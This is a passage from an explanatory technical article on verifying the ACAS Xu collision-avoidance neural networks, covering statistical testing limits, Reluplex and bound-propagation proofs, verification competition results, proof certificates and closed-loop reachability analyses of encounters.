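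One likely reason is that the tables differ. The training table had about 2.7 million states for each combination of previous advisory and τ, whereas the certified tables, which use ten values of τ, have about 9 million. If the released networks were trained on a table of the earlier size, at least 70 per cent of the states in the 2026 comparison were not in their training data. The scores in the tables may also have changed, because the official standard appeared in 2020, three years after the networks. Some of the outputs that Boniol and colleagues counted as errors may therefore match an older table.

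The networks also differ, because the 2.02 per cent is for the single large network, whereas each released network is far smaller and covers only one value of τ. Boniol and colleagues chose the first network for each previous advisory, the one for τ = 0. They describe comparing it with all the states in each test set but do not say whether they limited the sets to τ = 0. If they did not, nine tenths of the states had a τ that the network was not meant for. As τ grows, the region of strong turns shrinks, so a network for τ = 0 would tend to give strong turns where the table gives weak ones.

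The penalty for ending alerts early is a less convincing explanation. If the released networks depend on other software to add this penalty, testing them alone would overstate how often they advise clear of conflict. But the penalty never applies when the previous advisory was clear of conflict, and the network for that case kept the smallest share of turns.

The low figures also do not look like the result of one badly trained network, because whatever causes them affects separately trained networks in much the same way. Left and right turns are mirror images, so networks for opposite previous advisories should perform about equally well. On turn states they do. The two networks for weak turns score 69.95 and 68.53 per cent, and the two for strong turns score 59.58 and 59.87 per cent.

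The 2026 comparison is good evidence that the released networks are not accurate copies of the certified tables, although much research treats the networks as stand-ins for ACAS Xu. It is weaker evidence about how well a network could copy those tables if trained on them. Testing that would require training new networks on the certified tables, evaluating each one only at its own τ, and reporting the agreement on turns separately.

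It would also help to separate the errors by kind, because giving a strong left turn instead of a weak one counts the same as giving "clear of conflict" with an intruder close ahead. The 2016 simulations show that disagreement and collision risk can be only loosely connected. Besides the network, Julian and colleagues tested "origami" compression, which stores similar parts of the table only once. One version gave a different advisory from the table in 11.6 per cent of states, yet its NMAC rate was almost unchanged, at 155.4 per million. However, it alerted more often (in 62.6 per cent of encounters) and produced more reversals. Another version differed in 6 per cent of states and had only 129.6 NMACs per million, but alerted in 65.3 per cent of encounters. A compressed controller can thus compensate for many wrong advisories by alerting more often, so a low collision rate doesn't prove that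 it copies the table faithfully.

### What testing can never show

Suppose a network goes through n independent encounters without a single failure. Its true failure rate p need not be zero, since a rare failure may simply not have come up. The probability of seeing no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

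p ≈ 3/n

If a test of 10 million encounters produces no failures, we can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below three in 10 million. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A test of this size has a 90 per cent chance of missing a fault that shows up once in 100 million encounters.

The real situation is less favourable because even the updated table had 147 NMACs per million encounters, so a tester has to look for an increase over that rate. By the rough estimate above, two standard errors in the 10-million test come to about 108 NMACs. A network could therefore cause about 11 extra NMACs per million, 7 per cent more than the table, and the difference could still be due to chance. Running identical encounters with both controllers would narrow this margin. Random simulation also spends many of its runs on encounters that are easy to resolve, whereas a systematic search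 can target those that end in collision.

Aviation rules usually require that a failure which could destroy an aircraft occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA explained in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) why testing cannot establish such a low rate. By the rule of three, the test would have to run for three billion hours without failure, which is about 340,000 years, or 340 years with a thousand systems running in parallel. Installing several independently written programs does not avoid the problem, because they may fail on the same inputs, and ruling that out would also take too much testing.

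Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They considered a system that has run for t hours without failure and about which nothing else is known. Under their assumptions, the probability that it will run for another s hours without failure is

t / (t + s)

When s = t, this is one half. After 10,000 hours without failure, the chance of surviving another billion hours is about one in 100,000. Anyone more confident than that must have other reasons, such as a simple design or a mathematical proof.

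In principle, simulated encounters can get around the limit on flight hours. If an aircraft had a dangerous encounter once in 1,000 flight hours (an invented figure), a billion hours would contain a million such encounters. It would then be enough to simulate three million without a failure due to the network, which is feasible. But the result would depend on how accurate the encounter model is. If the model made the encounters that trigger a fault ten times too rare, the fault would be ten times as frequent in real flight as in the simulation. Checking how often the rarest encounters happen would require the flight hours that the simulation was supposed to replace.

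### Calculating bounds on the probability of a violation

A newer approach replaces random samples with proofs about whole regions of inputs. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) calculate how likely a network is to violate a given property when its inputs are uncertain. They assume that each input follows a bell curve around its measured value, as is common for sensor noise.

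The program divides the possible inputs into boxes. For each box, an existing tool called CROWN calculates limits on the network's outputs. A box is decided if these limits show that all its inputs satisfy the property or that all of them violate it. The program splits the undecided boxes further, starting with the most probable. To choose where to split, it samples points near the boundary between satisfying and violating inputs, which lets it cover the rest with a few large boxes. The samples only guide the splitting, so an unlucky sample slows the program but cannot make the result wrong.

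If boxes with a total probability of 90 per cent satisfy the property and boxes with a total probability of 3 per cent violate it, the remaining 7 per cent is undecided. The true probability of satisfying the property is then certain to lie between 90 and 97 per cent, whereas a 95 per cent confidence interval could miss the true value.

Li and colleagues tested nine of the released ACAS Xu networks on a property that restricts the score for clear of conflict. For one network, their method put the probability of satisfying the property between 92.3 and 97.2 per cent, so at least 2.8 per cent of the inputs, weighted by probability, violate it. For another, the range was 97.3 to 100 per cent, so there may be no violations. The share of inputs left undecided ranged from 1.5 to 7.6 per cent, after 47 to 386 seconds of parallel computation. A simpler method that always halves the longest side of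 a box did not finish within two hours for any network. An earlier method, ProbStar, left 4.6 to 12 per cent undecided but was often better at proving violations. For one network, it proved that at least 0.3 per cent of the inputs violate the property, while the new method could not rule out that none do. Using both methods together would give a narrower range than either alone.

These ranges are still wide. Ten thousand random inputs would estimate the same probabilities to within about 0.4 percentage points, although without certainty. The results also depend on the assumed bell curves and concern single decisions, so they do not give a collision rate. To show that violations are rarer than one in a billion, the program would have to leave less than a billionth of the probability undecided. In these tests, it stopped splitting any box whose probability fell below one in 100,000.

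## Proving properties of a single decision

A proof can cover every input in a region because a ReLU network is a linear formula wherever none of its units switches between zero and a positive value. A computer can use this to prove statements such as "when an intruder is close ahead and approaching, the network never advises 'clear of conflict'" for all of the infinitely many inputs that fit the description. This is called an open-loop property because it covers one decision of the network and not what happens to the aircraft afterwards.

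In 2017 Katz, Barrett and colleagues used a program called Reluplex to prove such properties of the ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 hidden units each. Earlier programs of this kind had handled networks with only 10 to 20 hidden units.

### How Reluplex searches for a violation

To check a property, the user specifies a region of inputs and a forbidden output, and Reluplex searches the region for an input that produces that output. If it proves that none exists, the property holds throughout the region.

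The program first turns the network into a list of conditions. It gives each hidden unit two variables, b for the weighted sum that enters the ReLU and f for the value that comes out. The weighted sums are linear equations, and the region and the forbidden output are linear inequalities. The simplex method, a standard algorithm, can quickly find values that satisfy such linear conditions or show that none exist.

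The remaining conditions, f = max(0, b), are not linear, but each has only two cases. The unit is active, with b at least 0 and f = b, or inactive, with b at most 0 and f = 0. Choosing a case for every unit would make the problem linear, but with 300 units there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰.

Reluplex therefore delays choosing whether each unit is active or inactive. It first ignores the ReLU conditions, finds values that satisfy all the other conditions, and then repairs the units where f does not match b. A repair may break another condition, which the program then repairs. It splits the problem into an active and an inactive case only after repairing the same unit five times. It also keeps upper and lower bounds on every variable, which often show that a unit can only be active or only inactive. In the ACAS Xu networks, splitting on about 10 per cent of the units was often enough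 to resolve the rest.

### A proof by hand

A network with one input and two hidden units shows why splitting helps. Let x be the distance to the side at which an intruder will pass, in thousands of feet, with negative numbers for the left:

- first hidden unit: h₁ = ReLU(x)
- second hidden unit: h₂ = ReLU(−x)
- output: y = 3 − h₁ − h₂

The output y is the score for a turn minus the score for "clear of conflict", so the network advises a turn when y is positive. The property to prove is that it advises a turn for every x from −2 to 2.

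The simplest method works out the range of each unit separately. Both h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 2, so y is at least 3 − 2 − 2 = −1. This does not settle the question, because the bound allows y to be negative. The bound is too loose because it assumes h₁ and h₂ can both equal 2 at once, when h₁ = 2 requires the intruder to pass far to the right and h₂ = 2 requires it to pass far to the left.

We now split on the first unit. If x is 0 or more, then h₁ = x and h₂ = 0, so y = 3 − x, which is at least 1. If x is 0 or less, then h₁ = 0 and h₂ = −x, so y = 3 + x, which is also at least 1. The property therefore holds for every x in the range. One split was enough for both units because the sign of x decides the case for each.

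Reluplex would look for an x with y ≤ 0. Without the ReLU conditions, x = 0, f₁ = 2 and f₂ = 1 would work, since they give y = 0. But f₁ should be 0 when x is 0. Changing x to 2 fixes the first unit, but f₂ should then be 0 instead of 1, and correcting it raises y to 1, so y ≤ 0 no longer holds. The repairs keep cycling until Reluplex splits a unit into its active and inactive cases and finds a contradiction in each.

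If the constant in the output were 1.5 instead of 3, the property would be false. For example, x = 1.8 gives y = −0.3, which anyone can confirm by running the network.

### Why no method is fast on every network

Katz and colleagues also showed that the problem is NP-complete. Checking a proposed counterexample is easy, but finding one can be as hard as 3-SAT, a logic problem that no known algorithm can always solve in a manageable time. Solving a 3-SAT problem means deciding whether a set of variables can each be made true or false so that every clause in a list is satisfied, where a typical clause is "A is true, or B is true, or C is false".

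A network can represent this problem. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false, so that "C is false" becomes 1 − C. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are the three parts of a clause, then

1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

is 1 when at least one part is true and 0 when none is. With n clauses, the sum of these outputs reaches n only if all the clauses are satisfied. A program that could quickly tell whether the network's output can reach n would solve 3-SAT just as quickly.

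The inputs could also be fractions, in which case three parts of one third each would satisfy a clause. The condition that the paper adds to prevent this does not work, because an input of 0.5 also meets it. An easy repair is to require x − ReLU(2x − 1) to be zero for every input x, since between 0 and 1 this expression is zero only at the two ends.

The result concerns the worst case, and a particular network may be much easier to verify. Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with general-purpose solvers on eight simple problems about two ACAS Xu networks, with a four-hour limit. Reluplex solved all eight, in 2 to 93 seconds each. The best of the others, the commercial solver Gurobi, solved three.

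### The ten properties and what Reluplex proved

Katz and colleagues then wrote ten properties that the ACAS Xu networks should have. The times below are totals over all the networks for which Reluplex reached an answer.

| | Property | Networks | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant and much slower intruder: the cost of clear of conflict is at most 1,500 | 45 | proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
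| 2 | Same situation: clear of conflict is never the worst advisory | 36 | proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 hours |
| 3 | Intruder close ahead and approaching: never clear of conflict | 42 | proved for all | 8 hours |
| 4 | Intruder close ahead, flying the same way but slower: never clear of conflict | 42 | proved for all | 3 hours |
| 5 | Intruder near and approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | proved | 5 hours |
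| 6 | Intruder far away: clear of conflict | 1 | proved | 50 hours |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | no answer | |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advisory weak left: clear of conflict or weak left | 1 | false | 11 hours |
| 9 | Intruder nearby, previous advisory weak right: strong left | 1 | proved | 28 hours |
| 10 | Intruder far away, previous advisory strong left: clear of conflict | 1 | proved | 6 hours |

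In the actual tests, each description stands for exact limits on the inputs. Property 3, for example, applies when

1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960

with distances in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second. The intruder is then almost straight ahead and flying almost exactly the opposite way. Since the released networks give costs instead of scores, the property requires

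C(clear of conflict) > min C(a)

where the minimum runs over the four turns. To look for a violation, Reluplex adds four inequalities which state that clear of conflict costs no more than each of the turns.

Two of the properties turned out to be false. For property 8, Reluplex found an input for which the network's output differed from the table's. Simulations had already revealed the same discrepancy, and Katz and colleagues planned to retrain the network. Property 2 failed on 35 of 36 networks. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so after a turn they may rank "clear of conflict" last even when the intruder is more than ten miles away. Katz and colleagues decided that this behaviour was acceptable.

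The ten proofs cover only a small part of what the networks can encounter. Coverage can be estimated roughly by multiplying together the fractions of each input's range that a property includes. By this measure, property 3 covers about one part in 40 million of a network's input space, and none of the proved properties covers more than about 0.05 per cent. Property 4 requires the two headings to be exactly equal, so it does not cover an intruder whose heading differs by even a hundredth of a degree. Only property 7 covers the whole input space, and Reluplex could not prove or disprove it. The measure ignores how likely or dangerous the situations are.

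Katz and colleagues also tested robustness, meaning whether small changes in the inputs leave the advisory unchanged. They chose five arbitrary input points for one network. At one point, they used Reluplex to prove that changing each value by up to 0.05, presumably after rescaling, could alter the advisory, but changing each by up to 0.025 could not. No useful network can be robust in this sense everywhere, because the advisory has to switch from clear of conflict to a turn somewhere. An alternative is to require that similar inputs always give similar scores. Proving this with Reluplex requires analysing two copies of the network together, which worked only for small networks.

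### Bounds that keep track of the inputs

The verifiers that now outperform Reluplex start by computing bounds on the output and split the problem only where those bounds are too loose. They avoid much of the looseness in the hand-worked example by expressing each bound as a linear function of the inputs instead of a fixed number.

In that example, x runs from −2 to 2. On a graph, ReLU(x) never rises above the straight line that joins its values at the two ends, 0 and 2. The same holds for ReLU(−x), whose line slopes the other way:

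- h₁ ≤ (2 + x) / 2
- h₂ ≤ (2 − x) / 2

Adding the two lines cancels x, so h₁ + h₂ is at most 2 and y is at least 1. This proves the property without any split, whereas using separate ranges for the units showed only that y is at least −1.

For larger networks, the program carries such lines through all the layers, a method called bound propagation. Each unit that could be either active or inactive loosens the bounds, and this looseness can build up over six layers. If the final bound does not decide the property, the program divides the problem, either by cutting the input region into smaller boxes, as Li and colleagues did for their probability ranges, or by considering a unit's active and inactive cases separately. It then computes bounds for each part and divides any undecided parts again, which is called branch and bound. Cutting up the input region is practical for the ACAS Xu networks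 because they have only five inputs.

The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, combines the two methods. It builds on CROWN, which Li and colleagues also used. The α refers to adjusting the lines to tighten the bounds, and the β to accounting for the splits when computing the bounds. Bound propagation consists mostly of multiplying matrices, so a graphics processor can work on many parts of the problem at once.

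### What verifiers can do now

Developers have compared their verifiers in a yearly competition since 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranked α,β-CROWN first across all the benchmarks, followed by NeuralSAT and PyRAT. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) ranked α,β-CROWN first again, followed by a newcomer called Vibecheck.

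One of the 2026 benchmarks consists of the ten ACAS Xu properties. Properties 1 to 4 apply to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, which makes 186 problems. Each problem has a time limit of 116 seconds. The table shows eight of the 13 programs.

| Program | Proved | Found false | Total of 186 | Wrong or invalid answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 139 | 47 | 186 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 139 | 47 | 186 | 0 |
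| Vibecheck | 139 | 47 | 186 | 0 |
| CORA | 137 | 47 | 184 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 139 | 44 | 183 | 0 |
| nnenum | 139 | 44 | 183 | 1 |
| SobolBox | 115 | 42 | 157 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 54 | 38 | 92 | 0 |

Reluplex took about ten days of computing to reach 166 answers. Three programs have now settled all 186 problems, including property 7. The first 45 problems in the detailed results appear to be property 1 on each of the networks. PyRAT proved each of them in 1.1 to 2.8 seconds and Vibecheck in 3.3 to 5.4 seconds, excluding startup time. Reluplex could prove property 1 on only 41 networks, and took 2.7 hours on average for each. The newer programs had the advantage of a machine with 32 processor cores and a graphics processor.

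SuperSimple, a deliberately basic program, shows how much splitting contributes. It looks for counterexamples and then tries bound propagation, but never splits a problem. It proved only 54 of the 139 properties that hold.

A high score in the competition is evidence that a program usually gives the right answer, but not that it has proved anything. SobolBox, for example, evaluates the network at many sample points and reports that a property holds if none of the outputs it finds violates that property. Its developer acknowledges that this is not a proof. All 115 of its "proved" answers on ACAS Xu still counted as correct, because the competition rejects such an answer only if another program finds a valid counterexample.

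### Real numbers and the aircraft's arithmetic

The proofs treat a network as a function of real numbers, whereas computers round the result of every calculation. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, for example, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000. Subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0, but doing the subtraction first gives 1. Two computers that add the same weighted inputs in different orders can therefore get slightly different scores, which can change the advisory selected when two are nearly tied.

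Rounding can also invalidate the proof itself. Reluplex uses ordinary rounded arithmetic because exact fractions would have made it at least ten times slower. It checks the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and rebuilds its equations if the error exceeds one millionth. Katz and colleagues said this increases confidence in the results but does not guarantee them. A verifier can avoid the problem by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. PyRAT's developers say their program accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor, but they do not say so for graphics processors.

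Even a verifier that handled its own rounding perfectly would not account for rounding on the aircraft's computer. One remedy would be to prove each property with a safety margin. For example, the verifier would prove that a turn scores lower than clear of conflict by at least some fixed amount. Engineers would then have to show that rounding on the aircraft's computer can never shift the scores enough to close that gap.

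The competition has faced the same problem. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a small tolerance, so one program could correctly prove a property while another received credit for refuting it. In 2026 the inputs had to meet the limits exactly, and the organisers recalculated the outputs with one fixed version of a standard program. If an output missed its limit by no more than 0.0001, the counterexample still earned points but did not count against programs that had proved the property. Ladner and colleagues admit that the status of a borderline counterexample can still depend on the software that runs the network.

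### Proofs that a simple program can check

Verifiers can have bugs. Eight of the 13 programs in the 2026 competition gave at least one wrong or invalid answer on the main benchmarks. α,β-CROWN had one, on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples, NeuralSAT had 94, and Agate, a newcomer, had 955. Not all of these are false proofs. Agate's developer blames a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples. The organisers also use problems with known answers, including networks built from 3-SAT formulas in much the way described above. Vibecheck, which its developers created in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code, made no errors on the main benchmarks, but a clean record in a competition does not guarantee that a program's next answer will be correct.

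A verifier's answer would be easier to trust if another program could check it. Running the network is enough to check a counterexample, but a claim that no counterexample exists needs a certificate. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) describes this certificate as a tree that records every split. Each branch ends with a list of multipliers that combine the linear conditions into an obvious contradiction.

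The hand-worked example needs a tree with two branches. In the branch where x is 0 or more, a violation would have to satisfy

- y + f₁ + f₂ = 3
- y ≤ 0
- f₁ ≤ 2
- f₂ ≤ 0

Adding the three inequalities, each with multiplier 1, gives y + f₁ + f₂ ≤ 2, which contradicts the first line. The other branch is symmetric. A checker must confirm that the two branches cover all cases, that each bound follows from the conditions, and that the sums are right. It needs no search strategy and can be much simpler than the verifier. It can also use exact fractions, which removes the effect of the verifier's rounding.

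The difficulty is the size of the certificates. Reluplex made about 37,000 splits for each network on which it proved property 1, and a certificate would have to account for all of them and justify the bounds the verifier computed, many of which turn out not to matter. Isac and colleagues trace which bounds each contradiction depends on and delete the rest while the verifier is still running. In tests, their best method made the certificates 37 to 82 per cent smaller on average and cut checking time by 30 to 88 per cent, but made the verifier 7 to 20 per cent slower. The competition does not yet require certificates, although Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal.

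With certificates, an authority could rely on a small checker instead of a large verifier. It would still need evidence that the aircraft's computer runs the same network and that rounding on that computer does not invalidate the proof.

### Where the properties came from

A more basic objection is that the properties cannot have come from the official standard for ACAS Xu, because Katz and colleagues wrote them in 2017, more than three years before it appeared. The paper presents the properties as desirable behaviour and illustrates them with a plot of the advisories around the ownship. When almost every network violated property 2, Katz and colleagues accepted the networks' behaviour, which suggests that the property was never a firm requirement. Boniol and colleagues found that the certified tables themselves violate some of the ten properties, so a network that satisfied all ten would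 have to disagree with the tables in places.

This does not make the method less useful, since a verifier can just as well test properties from a standard. Results for other properties may be less reassuring. The 2026 competition included 50 new problems about whether ACAS Xu networks are monotonic, meaning that an output moves in only one direction as an input increases. Four programs found a counterexample to every one. Ladner and colleagues do not say which inputs and outputs the problems concern, so it is unclear whether these failures matter for safety.

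Some of the proved properties also apply too late to prevent a collision. Property 5 requires a strong right turn when the intruder is 250 to 400 ft away, which is within the 500 ft that defines a near mid-air collision. In property 3, the aircraft are at most 1,800 ft apart and approaching each other at 1,940 ft per second or more, so they meet in less than a second. In that time, even a strong turn moves the ownship only about 20 ft to the side. Avoiding a collision depends on the advisories in the preceding seconds, which the property does not cover.

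## Proving that the aircraft stays clear over a whole encounter

A collision avoidance system gives a new advisory every second, and a series of advisories that each look right can still end in a collision. Suppose an intruder is slightly above the ownship and the system advises a descent. The pilot is three seconds behind and still following an earlier advisory to climb, so the ownship rises past the intruder's altitude. The intruder is now below, so the system advises a climb, just as the pilot begins the descent. If this repeats, the two aircraft can stay at nearly the same altitude until they collide. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, found this pattern in networks for VerticalCAS, the open-source system that advises climbs and descents.

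Proofs about single decisions cannot rule out such a failure. Ruling it out requires a proof of closed-loop safety, which means that an aircraft steered by the network second after second never reaches an unsafe state. This proof requires a model of how the aircraft move as well as a model of the network.

### One second of an encounter

With the released ACAS Xu networks, each second has three steps:

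1. The network for the previous advisory and the current τ (the time to loss of vertical separation) selects a new advisory.
2. The ownship turns at the advised rate for one second while the intruder flies on.
3. The new positions become the next inputs, and the new advisory becomes the previous one, which may bring in a different network.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, list one encounter second by second. The first alert, a weak right turn, comes when the intruder is 59,661 ft away at a bearing of 63.4 degrees. A second later the distance is 58,493 ft, and the bearing has increased to 64.9 degrees because the ownship has turned away from the intruder. The system now switches to the network for a previous advisory of weak right.

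A one-minute encounter has 60 such rounds. With five possible advisories in each round, there are about 10⁴² possible sequences, and each can begin from infinitely many positions. Researchers therefore follow whole sets of positions at once, either forwards from every possible start or backwards from every possible collision.

### Forwards from every possible start

Julian and Kochenderfer divided the encounter states of VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS into small boxes, or cells, with the smallest near the ownship. For each cell, they used ReluVal, a verifier based on bound propagation, to find every advisory the network could give there. They assumed that the network could give any of these advisories at any point in the cell, calculated where the aircraft could be one second later, and marked every cell that region touched as reachable.

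Take an invented VerticalCAS cell in which a level intruder is 200 to 210 ft above the ownship, and the ownship is climbing at 0 to 2 ft per second. The advisory is to descend, which the model treats as a downward acceleration of 12.2 ft/s². If h is the intruder's relative altitude and v the ownship's climb rate, their values one second later are

h′ = h − v + 6.1 and v′ = v − 12.2

So h′ lies between 204.1 and 216.1, and v′ between −12.2 and −10.2. The box with these sides is too large, because the aircraft cannot reach the corner where h′ = 216.1 and v′ = −10.2. The first value requires v = 0 and the second requires v = 2. Julian and Kochenderfer exclude such corners by also bounding 2h′ + v′, which equals 2h − v and so cannot exceed 420 here. The result still includes some states the aircraft cannot reach, because a whole cell counts as reachable even if the region only touches its edge.

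This over-approximation can make the reachable set too large but never too small. If the set contains no near mid-air collision (NMAC), no encounter that fits the model can end in one. An NMAC in the set may be a real danger, or it may be there only because the set is too large.

The calculation starts with all cells at the highest τ. For each later second, it also adds the cells at the edge of sensor range, where a new intruder could appear. It continues after τ reaches 0, because the aircraft may then stay close together for a long time. Once the set of cells stops changing from one second to the next, it will never change, so the proof holds for unlimited time.

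| | VerticalCAS | HorizontalCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Cells | 653,600 | 74.1 million |
| Queries to ReluVal | 52.5 million | 14.8 billion |
| Processor time for the queries | 5.5 hours | 227 hours |
| Smallest separation proved | 390 ft vertically | 1,046 ft horizontally |
| Set stops changing | 29 s after τ = 0 | 115 s after τ = 0 |

Both systems were therefore safe under the model, but the model is narrow. The VerticalCAS proof covers only intruders in level flight. The HorizontalCAS proof covers a single pair of speeds, 200 ft per second for the ownship and 185 for the intruder. The certified ACAS Xu tables have 144 pairs of speeds, and covering them all would take about 33,000 processor hours if each pair took as long as this one. That would still leave out the speeds in between. When Julian and Kochenderfer made the two speeds equal, they could not prove safety, because the analysis overestimated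 how close the intruder could get.

A proof also applies only to the exact weights it was made for. Christensen and colleagues cite the 2019 results as early guarantees for HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS, but the networks they trained for these systems would need their own proofs.

### Slow pilots, inexact turns and sensor error

A reachability proof has to assume that any pilot response the model allows could happen every time, even one that the designers of a score table could give a low probability. Julian and Kochenderfer therefore began with exact accelerations and turn rates, and widened the limits until the proof failed. For VerticalCAS, the proof held when the ownship's acceleration could deviate by 5 ft/s², but failed at 6 ft/s². The proved separation at 5 ft/s² was 101 ft, just above the 100 ft that defines an NMAC.

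HorizontalCAS had a much smaller margin for error, and even slight uncertainty in the turn rates made an NMAC reachable. Julian and Kochenderfer then lowered the penalty for alerts, recomputed the table and trained new networks. They could prove the new networks safe with turn rates off by up to 0.2 degrees per second, although these networks alert more often.

The calculation models pilot delay by keeping a record of recent advisories and assuming the pilot may follow any of them. With a delay of three seconds, VerticalCAS could reach many NMACs through the repeated reversals described above. Julian and Kochenderfer then added a rule that blocks a second reversal, and proved that the network is safe when combined with this rule.

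Julian and Kochenderfer modelled sensor error in HorizontalCAS by enlarging each cell by 5 per cent of its distance from the ownship. This made the ReluVal queries take about a hundred times as long, and the proof still failed. In many of the larger cells the networks could advise both a strong left and a strong right turn, so the calculation included paths in which the advice alternated between the two until the aircraft met. They suggest a rule against repeated reversals as a remedy, but did not test it in this case.

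*Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) examines how probable an NMAC is, rather than whether one is possible, for networks based on VerticalCAS.

### The table needs a proof too

A network that faithfully copies an unsafe table would also be unsafe, so it is useful that the forward method can test the table as well as the network. Irfan and colleagues applied it to ACAS sXu, the version for small drones, with the ownship fixed at 186 ft per second and the intruder at 142 ft per second. A grid of 6.9 million cells was too coarse to give a conclusive result, so they refined it to 34.6 million. The figures below are the minimum horizontal separations they could prove, in feet. Where a figure is under 500, they could not rule out an NMAC.

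| Turn rates off by up to | Table, any start | Network, any start | Table, same altitude | Network, same altitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0°/s | 781 | 1,000 | 2,756 | 2,601 |
| 0.1°/s | 410 | 819 | 1,789 | 2,545 |
| 0.2°/s | 280 | 475 | 1,778 | 2,438 |
| 0.3°/s | not given | not given | 541 | 993 |
| 0.5°/s | not given | not given | 460 | 820 |

Irfan and colleagues conclude that the network can be proved safe whenever the table can. That is a fair reading of the results, but they do not show that the network is safer than the table, because each figure is a lower limit and the excess in the calculation may be larger for the table.

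The allowance for turn rates also matters because a strong advisory nominally means 3 degrees per second, but both this study and the HorizontalCAS study list strong turns at 3.5 in their models. An aircraft that turns at exactly the nominal rate is therefore covered only when the allowance is at least 0.5. Only the last row of the table above meets this condition, and in that row the network passes but the drone table does not.

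### Safe regions worked out for the table

Another approach avoids following the aircraft through a whole encounter. In 2017 Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues had worked out by hand where each vertical advisory is safe. For example, a pilot in level flight who receives an advisory to climb at 1,500 ft per minute (25 ft per second) accelerates at a quarter of gravity for about three seconds and then climbs steadily. After τ seconds the ownship has gained about

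25τ − 39

feet, or 211 ft after ten seconds. A level intruder that is ten seconds away and no more than 111 ft above the ownship's present altitude will therefore pass at least 100 ft below it.

This condition is stricter than necessary because the system can change its advisory a second later. An advisory is "safeable" if, after the pilot has followed it for one second, the strongest climb or the strongest descent would still avoid the intruder. If the system gives a safeable advisory whenever one exists, an aircraft that starts in a safeable state stays safe. Reluplex can then check each decision separately.

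In *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (2019), Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues applied this test to nine VerticalCAS networks, which were larger than those in the forward proof. They replaced the curved boundaries with straight segments and split the problem into 42,032 queries. Reluplex found 3,957 counterexamples. In two thirds of them, a network advised "clear of conflict", in some cases when a collision was imminent.

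Many others come from a flaw in the test. The region where a climb is safeable and the region where a descent is safeable can meet at a single point, so the network would have to switch between the two at exactly that point, which no approximation will do reliably. Julian and colleagues were exploring a looser test that leaves out states with only one safeable advisory.

### Backwards from a collision

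Bak and Tran searched backwards, starting from all possible NMACs and working out which encounters could have led to them. They studied the released ACAS Xu networks over the full range of speeds, from 100 to 1,200 ft per second for the ownship and from 0 to 1,200 for the intruder. They assumed, in the system's favour, that sensors are perfect, the ownship follows each advisory exactly and at once, and the intruder flies straight at constant speed.

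They also rounded the state before it reached the network. At first they rounded positions to steps of 500 ft, speeds to 100 ft per second and headings to 1.5 degrees. All states in one rounding cell then get the advisory that the network gives for a representative point in the cell. This makes the number of different inputs finite, so a program can find the system's behaviour by running the network on each one. This method needs no verifier and works for networks of any size or type. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard had proposed rounding in 2021 as a way to prove properties of single decisions.

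The search divides the possible NMACs into 1,267,200 groups by position, heading, speeds, last advisory and whether the aircraft are at the same altitude throughout. If the last advisory in a group was strong right, the ownship spent the last second turning right at 3 degrees per second, so the program reverses that turn to find where the aircraft were one second earlier. It runs the networks on every rounded state in that region and drops any state where they would have advised something other than strong right, because the aircraft cannot have come from there. It takes the remaining states back another second, and so on.

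A search stops if no states remain, in which case nothing can lead to that group of NMACs. It also stops if it reaches a state where the aircraft are more than 60,760 ft apart, beyond the system's range. The program has then found a complete encounter that starts at a safe distance and ends in an NMAC. Because a turn at a known rate can be reversed exactly, the search doesn't build up excess as the forward method does.

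An encounter found this way might result from the rounding, so the program replays it with the original networks and unrounded inputs. If no NMAC occurs in the replay, the program halves one of the rounding steps and searches again. Bak and Tran prove that this process ends with either a proof that the rounded system is safe or an NMAC in the original system.

### How the early ACAS Xu networks fail

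The search usually found an NMAC in less than a minute on a server with 128 virtual processors, and the replays confirmed that the original networks were unsafe. Bak and Tran describe four examples in detail. Speeds are in feet per second.

| Ownship speed | Intruder speed | What happens | Final distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 1,113 | The ownship turns as soon as the intruder is in range, but too late | 309 ft |
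| 114 | 1,100 | The system turns the ownship back into the intruder's path | 254 ft |
| 964 | 1,198 | The ownship keeps turning right in the last seconds before the altitudes meet | 499 ft |
| 111 | 390 | The turn reverses when the bearing wraps round | 471 ft |

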